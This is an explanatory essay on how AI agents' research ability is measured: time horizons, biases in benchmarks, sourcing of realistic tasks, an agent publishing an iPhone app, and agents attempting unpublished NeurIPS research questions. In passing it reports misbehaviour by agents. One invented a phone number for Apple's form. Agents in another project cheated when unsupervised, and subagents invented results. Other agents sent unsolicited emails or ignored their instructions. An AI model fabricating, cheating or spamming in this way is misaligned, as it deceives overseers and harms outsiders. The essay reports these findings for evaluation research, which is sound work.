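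Horizons at high success rates are also sensitive to failures unrelated to task length. On the same October curve, if one request in ten is impossible, the 80% horizon falls to about a third of its value for possible requests. A stricter standard can have a bigger effect. Suppose reviewers reject half of the work that passes the tests, as METR's maintainers did, and that this share is the same even for the shortest tasks. The agent can then never reach 80%, so its 80% horizon is zero. A moderate difference in what counts as success could therefore make one horizon many times longer than another.

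Differences in how human time is measured could explain much of the remaining gap. METR's human times come from skilled professionals who are new to the code and the task. Naam accepts that an expert in the field might be up to ten times as fast. If the companies' estimates refer to such an expert, a 16-minute task at OpenAI could take one of METR's participants more than two and a half hours, and the gap would shrink to between three and four times. OpenAI describes its measure only as the estimated time a human would take, so we can't tell how much of this correction applies.

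The right measure depends on the question. A company that wants to know how much of its staff's time agents can save should use the staff's own speed, and a benchmark horizon would badly mislead it. METR's list of limitations also warns against using horizons this way, since a horizon of a given length doesn't mean that people can delegate every shorter task. Either measure can track progress from one model to the next, as long as evaluators use the same one throughout.

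The overall success rate also depends on which tasks staff give the agents. Suppose that in March agents succeed at 60% of routine tasks and 20% of hard ones, and staff give them 80 routine tasks and 20 hard ones. The agents complete 52. By October both success rates have risen by 15 percentage points, but staff now trust the agents more and give them 40 routine tasks and 60 hard ones. The agents complete 51, so the overall rate has fallen even though they have improved at both kinds of task.

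OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed what they delegate as the models improved, and it reported in September that they were delegating longer and higher-level work. That shift would make its figures understate progress. But researchers may also have learned which requests to avoid, which would make the figures overstate it. OpenAI could partly settle this by giving agents a random sample of its researchers' tasks, including ones they would normally do themselves, and timing its staff on the same sample.

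Ability is probably also part of the explanation. METR's maintainers rejected half of the passing code on identical tasks, where neither timing nor delegation could have made a difference. Naam is right that benchmark horizons are much longer than the tasks companies can hand over and expect to get back finished, but his figures of 33 and 41 don't show that agents are that many times less capable than the benchmarks suggest.

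### How benchmarks can understate ability

Clean scores can also underestimate how well models do real work. According to METR's list, benchmark developers mostly write tasks that models can't do yet but might manage within a year or two. They leave out tasks that current models can already do easily, because these add little to a new test, even if people do that kind of work every day. In the example at the start, this would be like dropping the easiest of the 40 clean tasks and reporting the success rate on the rest.

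METR's way of timing people may also make its tasks look shorter than they are. METR leaves failed attempts out of its time estimates because people often failed for irrelevant reasons, but someone who gives up after ten hours would probably have needed longer than that to finish. METR also averages successful times with a geometric mean, and an ordinary average would be about 25% higher. With longer task times, every model would get a longer time horizon for the same successes.

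Most benchmarks also allow only a single submission. A human developer whose pull request lacks documentation can add it after a reviewer comments, but the agents in METR's follow-up got no feedback. For this reason, METR says its results don't establish a fundamental limit on what the agents can do. It thinks better prompts could fix many of the code quality problems. The 2025 study also used a basic scaffold, with no project-specific instructions about style or tests.

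Tests can also reject good work. METR's follow-up assumed that maintainers would reject anything that had failed the tests, and a small check supported this, finding that the tests had wrongly rejected a valid solution for only one of 27 issues. OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark found a far higher share of flawed tests. The two results differ partly because the audit looked at problems that models often failed, where bad tests are likely to be more common, and partly because a flawed test doesn't reject every correct solution. METR's assumption could be poor for a strong model that fails only those difficult problems.

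More speculatively, human standards may matter less once AI systems do most of the maintenance. Documentation helps people who have forgotten how the code works or never knew, and an agent that can reread the whole project in a minute might need less of it. METR raises this possibility but thinks it somewhat unlikely, because good tests and readable code help any person or AI system working on a large project.

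### Faster research without autonomous agents

An agent can speed up research even if it usually fails on its own. Suppose a researcher gives a six-hour task to an agent that succeeds 35% of the time, as OpenAI's agents do on tasks of four to eight hours. She spends half an hour writing the request and checking the result, and does the task herself if the agent fails. On average this takes her 0.5 + 0.65 × 6 = 4.4 hours, so she works about 1.4 times as fast. If a failed attempt leaves her with a third of the work done, the average falls to 3.1 hours and she is nearly twice as fast.

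If failed attempts are worthless, the gain disappears once she spends more than 2.1 hours per task on requests and checking. Something similar may have happened in METR's earlier trial, where experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used early-2025 AI tools.

By 2026, coding agents seem to have started saving researchers time inside AI companies. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. These are hypothetical answers from employees of a company that sells such agents, but they are hard to reconcile with the agents saving no time.

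METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, gives stronger evidence. It relies on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. Yet staff told METR that they mostly used the models as assistants and that fully autonomous work contributed much less.

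Employees' own estimates were far higher. In informal polls, users of the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because people had answered with little effort and partly because speeding up one person's work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Both figures could be roughly right if AI helps with only some of the work. Making 55% of a project 12 times as fast and leaving the rest unchanged doubles the overall speed. Speeding up the 55% further would then add little, and progress would depend on the remaining 45%. OpenAI likewise expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks.

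It is harder to be sure that AI caused Anthropic's acceleration. Outsiders can't check the 80% estimate because of Anthropic's redactions. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in response that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say exactly how much. Naam argues that much of the acceleration visible in public data was Anthropic catching up with its competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR concedes that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison.

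Using this result to answer doubts about clean scores is also circular, because AECI is made of scores on easily verified tasks, and METR itself says the index may exaggerate the real improvement. If Anthropic's researchers used AI to produce many more automatically scored training tasks, the index could rise twice as fast while performance on the 60 tasks outside the benchmark improved no faster than before. Anthropic has not released monthly success rates on its researchers' own requests, like those OpenAI publishes, which would help show whether this is happening.

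## Where realistic research tasks come from

To test the work that clean benchmarks leave out, an evaluator must first find tasks that resemble what researchers really do and whose answers the agents have not seen. AI researchers were asking for tests like these before agents could make much of an attempt at them.

### What researchers wanted in 2024

Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for Epoch AI. Four had experience with large language models at leading companies or in major open-source projects, and the others worked on topics such as model architecture and interpretability. Owen asked them about two tests that evaluators were then developing. In one, an agent must replace a model's attention mechanism, which relates the words in a text to each other, with a more efficient version, then retrain the model and report its performance. In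 the other, the agent must fix a bug that appears when several operations run on a GPU at once.

Most of the eight thought these tests mattered. Five expected an agent that could run well-defined experiments, like the attention task, to speed up AI R&D significantly, and six expected the same of an agent that could fix bugs. One said such experiments took up 60% of their time, while another estimated the time saved at hours or days in a project of several months.

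The sceptics objected that the tasks were too easy and too well defined. One pointed out that a bug that produces an error message is much easier to find than one that lets the code run but makes the results mathematically wrong. Another participant described a more open-ended task, in which a model scores 75% on some test and the agent has to get it to 80%. Nothing is broken, so the agent has to decide what to change.

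Six participants also said that planning and choosing hypotheses are extremely important, although these seem to take little time compared with engineering and debugging. This is a problem for any benchmark that samples tasks in proportion to the hours people spend on them. If a researcher spends two days choosing a question and six months working on it, the choice takes under 2% of her working time, but a bad choice can waste the six months of work.

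Eight people are a small sample, and their estimates were guesses about agents that did not exist yet. Five of them would have preferred to measure how much faster researchers work with AI tools. Still, the sceptics' objection has held up fairly well. In 2026, Kirgis and colleagues found that agents could do all the engineering for two unpublished papers but did not make substantial progress on the research questions.

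### Turning finished work into tests

Engineers and researchers do realistic tasks every day, but they rarely leave behind anything that an evaluator could use. In 2026 Rowan Huang proposed a way to collect these tasks as a by-product of ordinary work:

1. Before starting a job, the engineer saves a copy of the code and writes down roughly what she wants to achieve.
2. She does the job as usual and saves the result.
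3. A language model uses her rough note and the finished work to write a fuller specification that an agent could carry out. It also writes conditions for a model judge, a language model that grades another model's work.
4. She checks that the conditions are sensible. Huang says that producing them is somewhat difficult and needs human attention.
5. An agent starts from the saved code and attempts the job. The model judge grades the result, or the engineer does so herself by asking whether it could have replaced her own work.

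This saves the evaluator from inventing the task, and the engineer's solution shows that the task can be done. If the diagnosis task took her 120 hours, paying someone else to work on it for as long at METR's minimum rate would cost $6,000, but her employer has already paid for her time.

Grading should also be quicker. Huang expects an engineer who has just finished the work to grade an attempt in less than 5% of the time it took to make the task, or at most six hours in this case. An outside expert would first have to learn the code and the problem. Huang also suggests that the total time spent grading a task should be similar to the time a person needs to do it, which allows about 20 graded attempts. The 5% is an expectation, not a measurement, and it depends on the engineer remembering the work well. If a new model comes out a year later, the engineer may have forgotten the details or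 left the company, and the evaluator would then have to rely on the model judge.

The specification can also give away too much. Suppose it took the engineer three weeks to discover that corrupted data caused the failure. A language model that has seen her solution may include an instruction to inspect the training data in the specification, which removes most of the difficulty. The judging conditions can also be too narrow, accepting only her approach even if another would have worked. She has to catch both mistakes in step 4, which may be hard because her own approach now seems obvious to her.

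Letting engineers choose which jobs to record introduces another bias. Suppose a team starts 100 jobs, and 70 go to plan while 30 change direction or come to nothing. An agent would succeed at 60% of the jobs that went to plan and 10% of the others, so its true success rate is 45%. But an engineer has little reason to tidy up the record of a job she gave up on, and she has no finished solution to base the judging conditions on. If the team records half of the jobs that went to plan and a tenth of the others, the test has 38 tasks and the agent succeeds at 56% of them.

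The bias could also make the test harder than engineers' work as a whole, if they already give their easy jobs to agents and record only the ones they do themselves. It would be better to pick jobs at random before anyone starts them and to keep the abandoned ones, with an explanation of why the engineer stopped. Huang concedes that exploratory research and strategy documents would still be hard to judge automatically, so such work would mostly be left out. He suggests testing some of the same skills through larger projects with fairly clear goals, where the agent still has to set priorities and manage its resources.

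The cost of any AI the engineer used is also worth recording, along with her hours. *Tracking difficulty with feature portfolios*, the second part of Huang's proposal, notes that few people will do long software tasks without AI help any more, so a purely human time is hard to get. It recommends adding the cost of the engineer's time to the cost of the AI. If an engineer works 40 hours at 50 dollars an hour and spends 300 dollars on agents, the task cost 2,300 dollars. The same task might cost half as much a year later, when agents are better and cheaper, so the paper proposes keeping separate, dated sets of tasks. The price someone would pay for the result is a worse guide to difficulty. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of real freelance programming jobs, the price of a job was only weakly related to how hard it was.

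### Open-world evaluations

An evaluator can also give the agent a real job instead of reconstructing one from its records. In May 2026, Kapoor and 17 colleagues proposed calling such tests "open-world evaluations". They judge whether a test qualifies by five features, none of which is decisive alone: the agent works in a real setting with live services or users; the job would take a person days or weeks; there are only one or a few tasks; people may help with obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested; and the evaluators mainly study the agent's logs (the detailed records of what it did) instead of computing a score.

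The group wants to know what agents can do under favourable conditions, because such abilities may soon become common. An average over many tasks is less useful for this. For example, if a CAPTCHA stops an agent during an online task, the attempt counts as a failure on a benchmark, but in an open-world evaluation the evaluator can solve the CAPTCHA and let the agent continue.

Kapoor and colleagues reviewed ten earlier cases, from February 2025 to March 2026. The table shows six of them.

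| Project | Duration | Cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing Pokémon Red | weeks | undisclosed | Made progress in the story, but got stuck in one place for about 80 hours |
| Writing a C compiler | two weeks | about $20,000 | Compiled the Linux kernel, but bug fixes began to break existing functions as the code grew |
| Writing a web browser | one week | $10,000 to $50,000 | Displayed simple websites, but was far from ready for the public |
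| Rebuilding Next.js, a web framework | about one week | about $1,100 | Covered 94% of the original's interface, with a lot of help from existing tests and software |
| Training a language model to act as a general-purpose computer | hours to days | $20 to $200 a month | Worked with human guidance, but both agents cheated when left alone |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | days | under $100 | Cut training time by 11% in two days |

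In the other cases, agents ran a small shop in Anthropic's office, pursued goals such as raising money for charity, built a design tool and did office work. Costs had no clear relation to difficulty, and often the only reports came from the people who ran the experiment.

The last two rows of the table are AI research, but the project on training speed is very close to the loss task. The agent changed the training code, ran it for five minutes at a time and kept the changes that improved its score. A test can therefore qualify as an open-world evaluation and still have a clear goal and an exact score.

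The group recommends that evaluators say in advance what they are measuring, and the reaction to the C compiler shows why. Admirers saw months of expert work done in two weeks, while critics pointed out that the program failed to compile the simplest standard example without extra setup. Both were right, but the admirers were judging how long agents can work productively, and the critics were judging whether anyone could use the result. The group's other five recommendations are to record every human intervention, study and publish the logs, have another agent watch for problems during the run, rehearse beforehand, and report the cost.

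The group tried most of these practices in the first trial of its own project, CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations). An agent had to write a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with OpenClaw, a popular scaffold, and had a virtual Mac, an email account and an Apple developer account. Writing the app was easier than publishing it, which required the agent to prepare screenshots, put a privacy policy online, fill in Apple's forms and deal with any objections from reviewers. The researchers spent about eight hours on setup, held two rehearsals, and told the agent that they would count any avoidable requests for help.

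The agent wrote a breathing-exercise app and submitted it within 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. The run cost about $1,000, but writing and submitting the app cost only $25. The rest went on checking every five minutes whether Apple had replied. Partway through the wait, the agent handed these checks to smaller helper agents without anyone suggesting it, and its running cost fell from $35 an hour to $3.

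People stepped in five times. Four of these were due to Apple's rules or faults in the setup, such as a login step that Apple does not let software approve and a scaffold crash. The fifth was avoidable, because the agent already had the login details it could not find. The agent also made up a phone number for Apple's form, which Kapoor and colleagues discovered only when they reviewed the logs, according to the essay version of their paper. Apple approved the app even though its sound switch does nothing, so approval was a fairly low bar.

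The trial tested messy work rather than AI research. The agent knew exactly what it had to achieve, and Apple decided whether it had succeeded. The agent never had to choose a hypothesis or interpret an unexpected result. Apple's reviewers raised no objections, so the trial did not test how the agent would respond to criticism. It is also weak evidence about long projects, because nearly all of its ten days were spent waiting. CRUX moved on to AI research with the trial by Kirgis and colleagues.

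### Choosing between sources of tasks

Evaluators can take research tasks from finished work, unpublished research questions or live projects, or they can invent their own. None of these options is best in every respect.

| Source | Realism | Contamination | Cost | Reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished work | High, but favours jobs that people completed | Low if the work is private | Low for the task, moderate for checking it | Good while the work stays private |
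| Unpublished questions | High | Low until someone publishes the answer | High, since experts must share and judge unpublished work | Poor after publication |
| Live projects | Highest | No finished answer exists, but parts may be online | High, since people must supervise each run | Poor, since the circumstances change |
| Invented briefs | Depends on the author | Low at first | High, since someone must write, test and attempt each task | Good while the brief stays private |

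Finished work is a risky source of tasks if it is public, because a model may have seen the solution. Witkin notes that about 34% of the tasks in HCAST, which supplied most of METR's longer tasks, have public solutions, although it is unclear how many of those METR used in its time-horizon paper. One of Owen's interviewees suggested inventing a bug similar to an obscure one from a public forum, but admitted that a model might remember the original and apply the same reasoning. Private code avoids most of the problem, but few companies will show theirs to outsiders.

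An advantage of using an unpublished question is that researchers thought it was worth months of their time. It stops being a fair test once the resulting paper is online and the agent can find it. Evaluators could still give the question to an older model without web access, but they are usually more interested in the newest models.

Live projects avoid the problem of known answers because nobody has the result yet. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, Anson Ho argues for giving up some rigour and testing AI on the work people actually do. He gave agents three tasks from his own office, one of which was to write an article on AI progress in 2025 in Epoch AI's style. Anyone who repeats this test in 2027 will have to allow for the articles on the subject published since. Live projects can also affect people who never agreed to take part. In one case Kapoor and colleagues reviewed,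 agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails.

Inventing a task gives the evaluator the most control, but it also makes it easy to choose one that suits agents. An early example is METR's *Bounty diverse hard tasks for LLM agents*, which called for tasks that would take a professional more than two hours, and ideally more than 20 in some cases. METR wanted tasks without loopholes or unexpected difficulties, and ones that suit agents' strengths, such as tasks they can do mostly by writing code. These requests are sensible because they make an agent's failures easier to interpret, but they also exclude much of what makes research hard.

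Unpublished questions and randomly chosen private work seem the most promising sources of tasks for testing research ability, because somebody needed the answers and no agent could have read them. Invented briefs are better for isolating a single skill.

### How much of the goal to specify

Whatever the source, the evaluator still has to decide how much to tell the agent. The diagnosis task can come in three versions, each of which includes the one before:

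- **Version A:** Find out why this training method fails at scale.
- **Version B:** The method clearly beats standard training at 100 million parameters, but its advantage is gone at 1 billion. We want the cause, and a setting that makes the problem go away is not enough.
- **Version C:** We suspect the learning rate, which nobody adjusted for the larger models. Train models of four sizes with five learning rates each, and repeat every run three times. If the best rate falls as the models grow, and using it restores at least half of the advantage, report the learning rate as the cause.

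Each sentence that the evaluator adds to Version A does part of the agent's work.

| Added information | What the agent no longer has to do |
|---|---|
| The advantage is gone at 1 billion parameters | Work out what "fails" means and where it happens |
| We want the cause | Judge what kind of answer would be useful |
| We suspect the learning rate | Come up with an explanation |
| Four sizes, five rates, three repeats | Design the experiment |
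| When to report the learning rate as the cause | Interpret the results |

In Version C, the agent carries out 60 training runs, and a script could grade most of the result. But if the true cause is corrupted data, as in the earlier example, an agent that follows Version C exactly may wrongly blame the learning rate and still get full marks, while an agent given Version A might have looked at the data.

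Version C is still a realistic test of a research engineer's job, since an engineer might well get such a brief from a colleague who has already done the thinking. But it is a poor test of the colleague's job. Failures on Version A are hard to interpret, but comparing all three versions helps if the evaluator has the resources to run them. An agent that succeeds with C but not B probably has trouble with hypotheses or experimental design, and one that succeeds with B but not A may have trouble working out what the problem is.

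Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, made a similar comparison by taking clear tasks in office work, programming and the use of software tools, and deleting one or two pieces of information about the goal, constraints, inputs or context. On the tool-use tasks, they counted a success if at least one of three attempts worked. Claude Opus 4.5 had solved all the original tasks, but its success rate fell to 60.5% with one piece missing and 38.7% with two.

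The size of this fall doesn't mean much, because Pu and colleagues chose half of these altered tasks from those that agents had failed every time in an earlier trial. When Opus 4.5 could ask a simulated user questions, its success rate rose to about 74% with one piece missing and 81% with two. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reviews other studies in which missing information also lowered performance and asking questions recovered part of the loss.

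In those tests, the simulated user knew exactly what was missing. In research, some of the missing information doesn't exist yet. If an agent with Version A asks what "fails" means, the researcher who set the task can answer, which in effect gives the agent part of Version B. But if the agent asks whether the learning rate is to blame, nobody can answer until someone does the research.

Answers to an agent's questions can replace some of its judgement. An agent that may ask anything could ask an expert what to try first, and the evaluator would then be testing the agent and the expert together. One solution is to answer only questions about the goal and the resources, and to record every answer. Penalising questions can also cause problems. Kapoor and colleagues think their agent may have invented a phone number partly because they had told it they would count avoidable requests for help.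 Explaining what "fails" means is also much more useful on the first day than after the agent has used most of its computing time on the wrong problem.

The compute budget changes the task in a similar way. If each of the 60 runs in Version C takes 20 hours on one GPU, the full set takes 1,200 GPU-hours. An agent with 5,000 GPU-hours can run everything and have 3,800 left to test other explanations, so it doesn't need to think very hard about which experiments matter. With 300 GPU-hours it can complete only 15 runs, so it has to choose them well. The smaller budget tests judgement more, provided 15 runs are enough for a good researcher to find the answer.

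A limit can also cause failures that have little to do with the ability being tested. If the CRUX team had capped spending at 500 dollars, its agent might have run out of money while waiting for Apple to review the app it had already finished.

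## Agents given the questions of unpublished papers

After the iPhone trial, Kapoor and colleagues needed a research question without a known answer and a judge who could recognise a good answer. Conference reviewers could serve as judges, and a few developers have submitted AI-written papers to them. Sakana, an AI company, submitted three papers by its AI Scientist-v2 system to a workshop in 2025, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Kirgis and colleagues consider this weak evidence, because a developer can cheaply generate and submit many papers and announce only the acceptances. Reviewers may also have just a few hours for each paper and know little about its topic.

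They instead used what they call a shadow evaluation, in which an agent works on the research question of an unpublished paper and the paper's authors grade the result.

### The procedure

The team first recruited researchers behind two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. David Africa and Konstantinos Voudouris of the UK AI Security Institute co-wrote one about the personalities of language models (the Personas paper). Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto co-wrote the other, about models that make predictions from tables (the TabPFN paper).

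The authors wrote one central question from each paper, with the background an agent would need but no hints about promising approaches. They also estimated how much computing a serious attempt would take. The agents had full web access but never saw the papers, neither of which was online.

Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at extra-high reasoning effort, in the OpenClaw scaffold. It had a Linux machine, $3,000 for model calls and separate credit for renting GPUs. It could check its remaining time and money at any time, and hand work to subagents (copies of the model with their own instructions). One subagent acted as a referee, with access only to the finished PDF and the NeurIPS review form. The agent could also send drafts to three outside AI reviewing services.

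The team first did trial runs of both projects with Opus 4.8's reasoning switched off. The papers from these runs were too poor to be worth the authors' time, and the agents had settled on an approach too quickly. For the main runs, the team therefore told the agents not to start writing for 48 hours unless a subagent judged that they had explored enough. The team made such changes only if they would help with machine-learning research in general, not just with one of the two questions.

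People intervened three times after the runs started. They fixed a fault in OpenClaw that crashed the agent's session. They extended the deadline from 120 to 144 hours because both agents had handed in drafts that their own referee rated "weak reject", along with a list of what they would do with more time. Finally, they asked for a more readable rewrite because the first versions were nearly incomprehensible.

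Africa and Nguyen then reviewed the papers on a NeurIPS form. Reviewers using the form score quality, clarity, significance and originality from 1 to 4, give an overall score from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), and rate their own confidence from 1 to 5. They also state what would change their minds. Meanwhile, the team read the agents' logs, which took more than a hundred hours according to AI as Normal Technology, a newsletter that two team members write for.

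### The two questions

The Personas question was whether researchers can separate a language model's personality into traits, and measure and control them by changing the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training). For example, a researcher might train a model to be more cautious, record how its weights changed, and add the same change to another copy. She could then try combining it with a change that makes the model more cheerful. The agent was asked for a method of this kind, evidence on whether the traits were independent, and at least one test of whether they affected behaviour it had not trained. The main alternative is activation steering, which alters a model's internal signals while it runs, without changing its weights.

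TabPFN and similar models take a table of labelled examples, such as patients with known diagnoses, and label new rows without further training. If the new rows differ from the examples, accuracy can fall without anyone noticing. For the TabPFN question, agents had to design a detector that would raise an alarm when a difference made the predictions materially worse and stay quiet when it did no harm, for instance when a hospital changed the units in one column. The detector had to work without the correct labels for the new rows. It also had to use something special about these models, so that the same idea would work less well, or not at all, on an ordinary classifier.

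Both briefs are closest to Version B of the diagnosis task, since they describe a useful answer but suggest no hypothesis.

### Two rejections

| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

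Africa objected mainly to how the agent had set up its study. The agent had picked five traits (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical) without stating a principle for the choice. It measured each trait mainly by counting how many of the model's words came from a list associated with that trait. But it had also trained the model on text typical of the trait, so a higher count might show only that the model had picked up the vocabulary. The agent conceded in its final paper that changing the weights worked no better than activation steering when both methods had the same capacity, and Africa could not see what problem the agent's method solved.

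The TabPFN agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none beat methods that ignore the model's internals, and concluded that no such signal would. Nguyen called this "proof by example" and objected to inferring from a few failures that success is impossible. He did not dispute the experiments, and wrote that in his own experience these particular signals don't work.

The agent had also proposed a simpler detector that uses only the model's predictions. It beat two established detectors on artificially altered data, with an AUROC of 0.76. (AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen harmful case a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would get 0.5.) On data with real differences, its AUROC fell to 0.60, and the agent had not run the two established detectors on that data. Nguyen thought the method was either identical to the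 method in one earlier paper or part of the method in another.

Both reviewers found the writing very hard to follow. Both papers also exceeded NeurIPS's nine-page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without review.

The agents did much better at the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, used hundreds of GPU-hours and produced complete papers. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing because of a missing system directory, the TabPFN agent found the cause and fixed it. The agents' surveys of earlier research impressed both reviewers, but little of that reading appeared in the final papers. The Personas agent cited 16 works, compared with 52 in the original paper, and the TabPFN agent cited 36, compared with 69.

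The agents also reported their results honestly. The Personas agent tested its main claim against a rival method with the same training budget and reported that the rival did better. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent, which had been told to check their work, caught every case. Kirgis and colleagues found no reward hacking. The only security lapse they mention was an agent saving an access token in its code repository.

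Other researchers had found that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it behave badly much more widely, an effect called emergent misalignment. The agent trained a model on only the style of such answers, and the bad behaviour did not spread, which Africa considered a significant finding. But he also thought the agent failed to produce emergent misalignment at all largely because of its small, home-made training sets. The finding may therefore come from the weak data that he criticised elsewhere in his review.

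### How the projects went wrong

Both reviewers thought the agents started with reasonable hypotheses, similar to their own early ideas. The problems began when the agents tested them. The Personas agent planned to compare three methods over 36 to 48 hours, but settled on the first after five hours. It also dropped its most ambitious claim, that traits would carry over to behaviour it had not trained, after an early test showed no effect.

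A small test often misses a real effect. If each test has a 30% chance of detecting a real effect, an agent with three correct hypotheses would reject all three about a third of the time (0.7³ = 34%). The agents also began with their most ambitious idea, so each mistaken rejection left them with a weaker one.

The TabPFN agent had rejected six approaches by the fourteenth hour. It spent the remaining time, more than 100 hours, on a paper arguing that such a detector was impossible. It never restarted the project, although it routinely used subagents for other jobs and could have given this one to a subagent with no knowledge of the failed attempts. Kirgis and colleagues accept that their design may have contributed, because it required a paper and gave the agent no option to report that it had nothing worth publishing.

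Criticism didn't get the agent to change course either. The TabPFN draft went through ten rounds of AI review, and the agent's own referee never accepted it. The final review made essentially the same objection as Nguyen, that negative results for six hand-designed statistics did not show that no advantage existed. The agent could have tested more signals or dropped the claim, but both agents responded to such objections by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Africa observed during the Personas run that the agent's hypothesis "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". By the end, the AI referee complained about a 40-line block of hedging in which the agent argued with imaginary reviewers.

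Part of the problem was that the AI reviews listed serious and trivial complaints together, and the agents gave them similar weight. The agents also trusted the most lenient outside service too much, which had recommended accepting early drafts. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI may already be better at recognising poor research than at producing good work. They add that they can't establish this from two bad papers, since a referee that rejected everything would have done just as well.

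Neither agent was short of money. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that the agent on Personas spent 1,130 dollars and the one on TabPFN spent 1,235. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its referee rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues think the agents misjudge what they can do in a given time because they learned from text written by people. Seven hours is not long for a person to fix a paper, but in that time an agent could reread and edit the whole paper hundreds of times.

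The agents also lost track of their instructions. The team had given each agent a 60-dollar review from refine.ink, the best of the outside services, but only one agent used it. Both acknowledged the rules on exploration early on and later ignored them. On a project this long, an agent has to compress its record of earlier work to make room for more, and instructions can get lost when it does. A script can't detect that a hypothesis has become boring, but a short one could check the page count and remind the agent of the unused review, so this failure looks easier to fix than the others.

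### The run with GPT-5.6 Sol

To check whether the problems came from OpenClaw, the team repeated the TabPFN project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the company's own scaffold, Codex, keeping the same time limit and budget for model calls. If the agent stopped early, a program restarted it with a fresh review of its draft by another copy of the model.

This agent made the opposite mistake, spending its whole 3,000 dollars in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. It used most of the money to try out hypotheses, which left little for properly testing the one it chose and only a few hundred dollars for writing. The draft had badly formatted figures and no appendices. The experiments were again too small, and Kirgis and colleagues saw no novel contribution in the paper.

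The agent that wrote the third paper improved on the Opus run in one respect, by using a real dataset whose contents had shifted, while the Opus agent had relied almost entirely on artificial changes. It also registered its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result honestly. The published expert reviews cover only the two Opus papers, so the evidence that the third paper was bad comes from the research team and AI reviewers.

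### What twelve collaborators expected

Before the main runs, twelve of the team's collaborators predicted what would happen. They knew how the scaffold worked but had not been told the research questions. However, one of the twelve, Africa, had helped write one of the questions and later graded the answer to it.

| Prediction | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The authors rate the paper a weak accept or better | Median chance of 30% | Neither paper came close |
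| The agent answers the question in a novel and defensible way, or impresses the reviewer, without a publishable paper | Median chance of 60% | Arguable: minor findings, but no real answer |
| It takes shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid | 10 of 12 | Yes |
| It gets stuck in a loop of errors it can't resolve | 9 of 11 | No |
| It cherry-picks or manipulates results | 7 of 11 | No sign of it |
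| The paper has obvious formatting faults | 7 of 11 | Yes |
| Its own review is less critical than the human one | 6 of 12 | Yes |

The collaborators underestimated the agents' engineering and honesty, but predicted the agents' judgement fairly accurately. Seven collaborators had named creativity and judgement as the most likely reason for failure.

The two rejections are weak evidence against most of these forecasts. If each paper had a 30% chance of success and the papers were independent, both would fail 49% of the time. One person put the chance of success at 95%, which would make two failures a 1-in-400 event, so the result counts heavily against that forecast. But it does little to distinguish a forecast of 10% from one of 40%.

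### Can agents not do open-ended research yet?

AI as Normal Technology's headline is that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. The two runs are weaker evidence for this than for the claim about engineering, because a failure may be due to the grader, the question, the time limit, the scaffold or the model.

Both graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and both had spent months on an approach of their own, which may have affected their grading. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) reports that 6,749 scientists who judged AI-generated ideas derived from their own papers preferred the ideas that resembled theirs. These scientists worked in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, but there is no obvious reason for AI researchers to be different. Africa wrote that the agent had missed the point of his paper, in a side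 comment that he said he would leave out of a formal review, and a reviewer who had not written that paper would not have had this complaint.

Kirgis and colleagues reply that the papers were so bad that the bias didn't matter, and they invite other experts to check. They could release the full materials only for Personas, because the TabPFN paper was still unpublished. Their reply seems right about the verdicts. Anyone can see that a paper is too long, or that it is circular to measure a trait with a word list when the agent trained that trait with similar words. AI referees, which had no work of their own to defend, also raised most of the same objections. But the bias may have affected the praise. The graders liked the agents' opening ideas, which resembled their own, and disliked the end results. Some of the contrast between promising hypotheses and poor follow-through may therefore come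 from the graders' tastes.

Some of the team's core members are known for arguing that runaway self-improvement by AI is unlikely to happen soon. They say so in the paper and admit that their views may have influenced which failures they noticed in the logs. To counter this, they recruited co-authors who disagreed with them, published the disagreements, and tried to fix the failures seen in rehearsal before the main runs. In future they would like "adversarial collaborators" on the core team. The co-authors still disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, reasoned badly or became locked into their early conclusions. The answer doesn't affect the scores, but it does affect any prediction about how easily developers can fix the problem.

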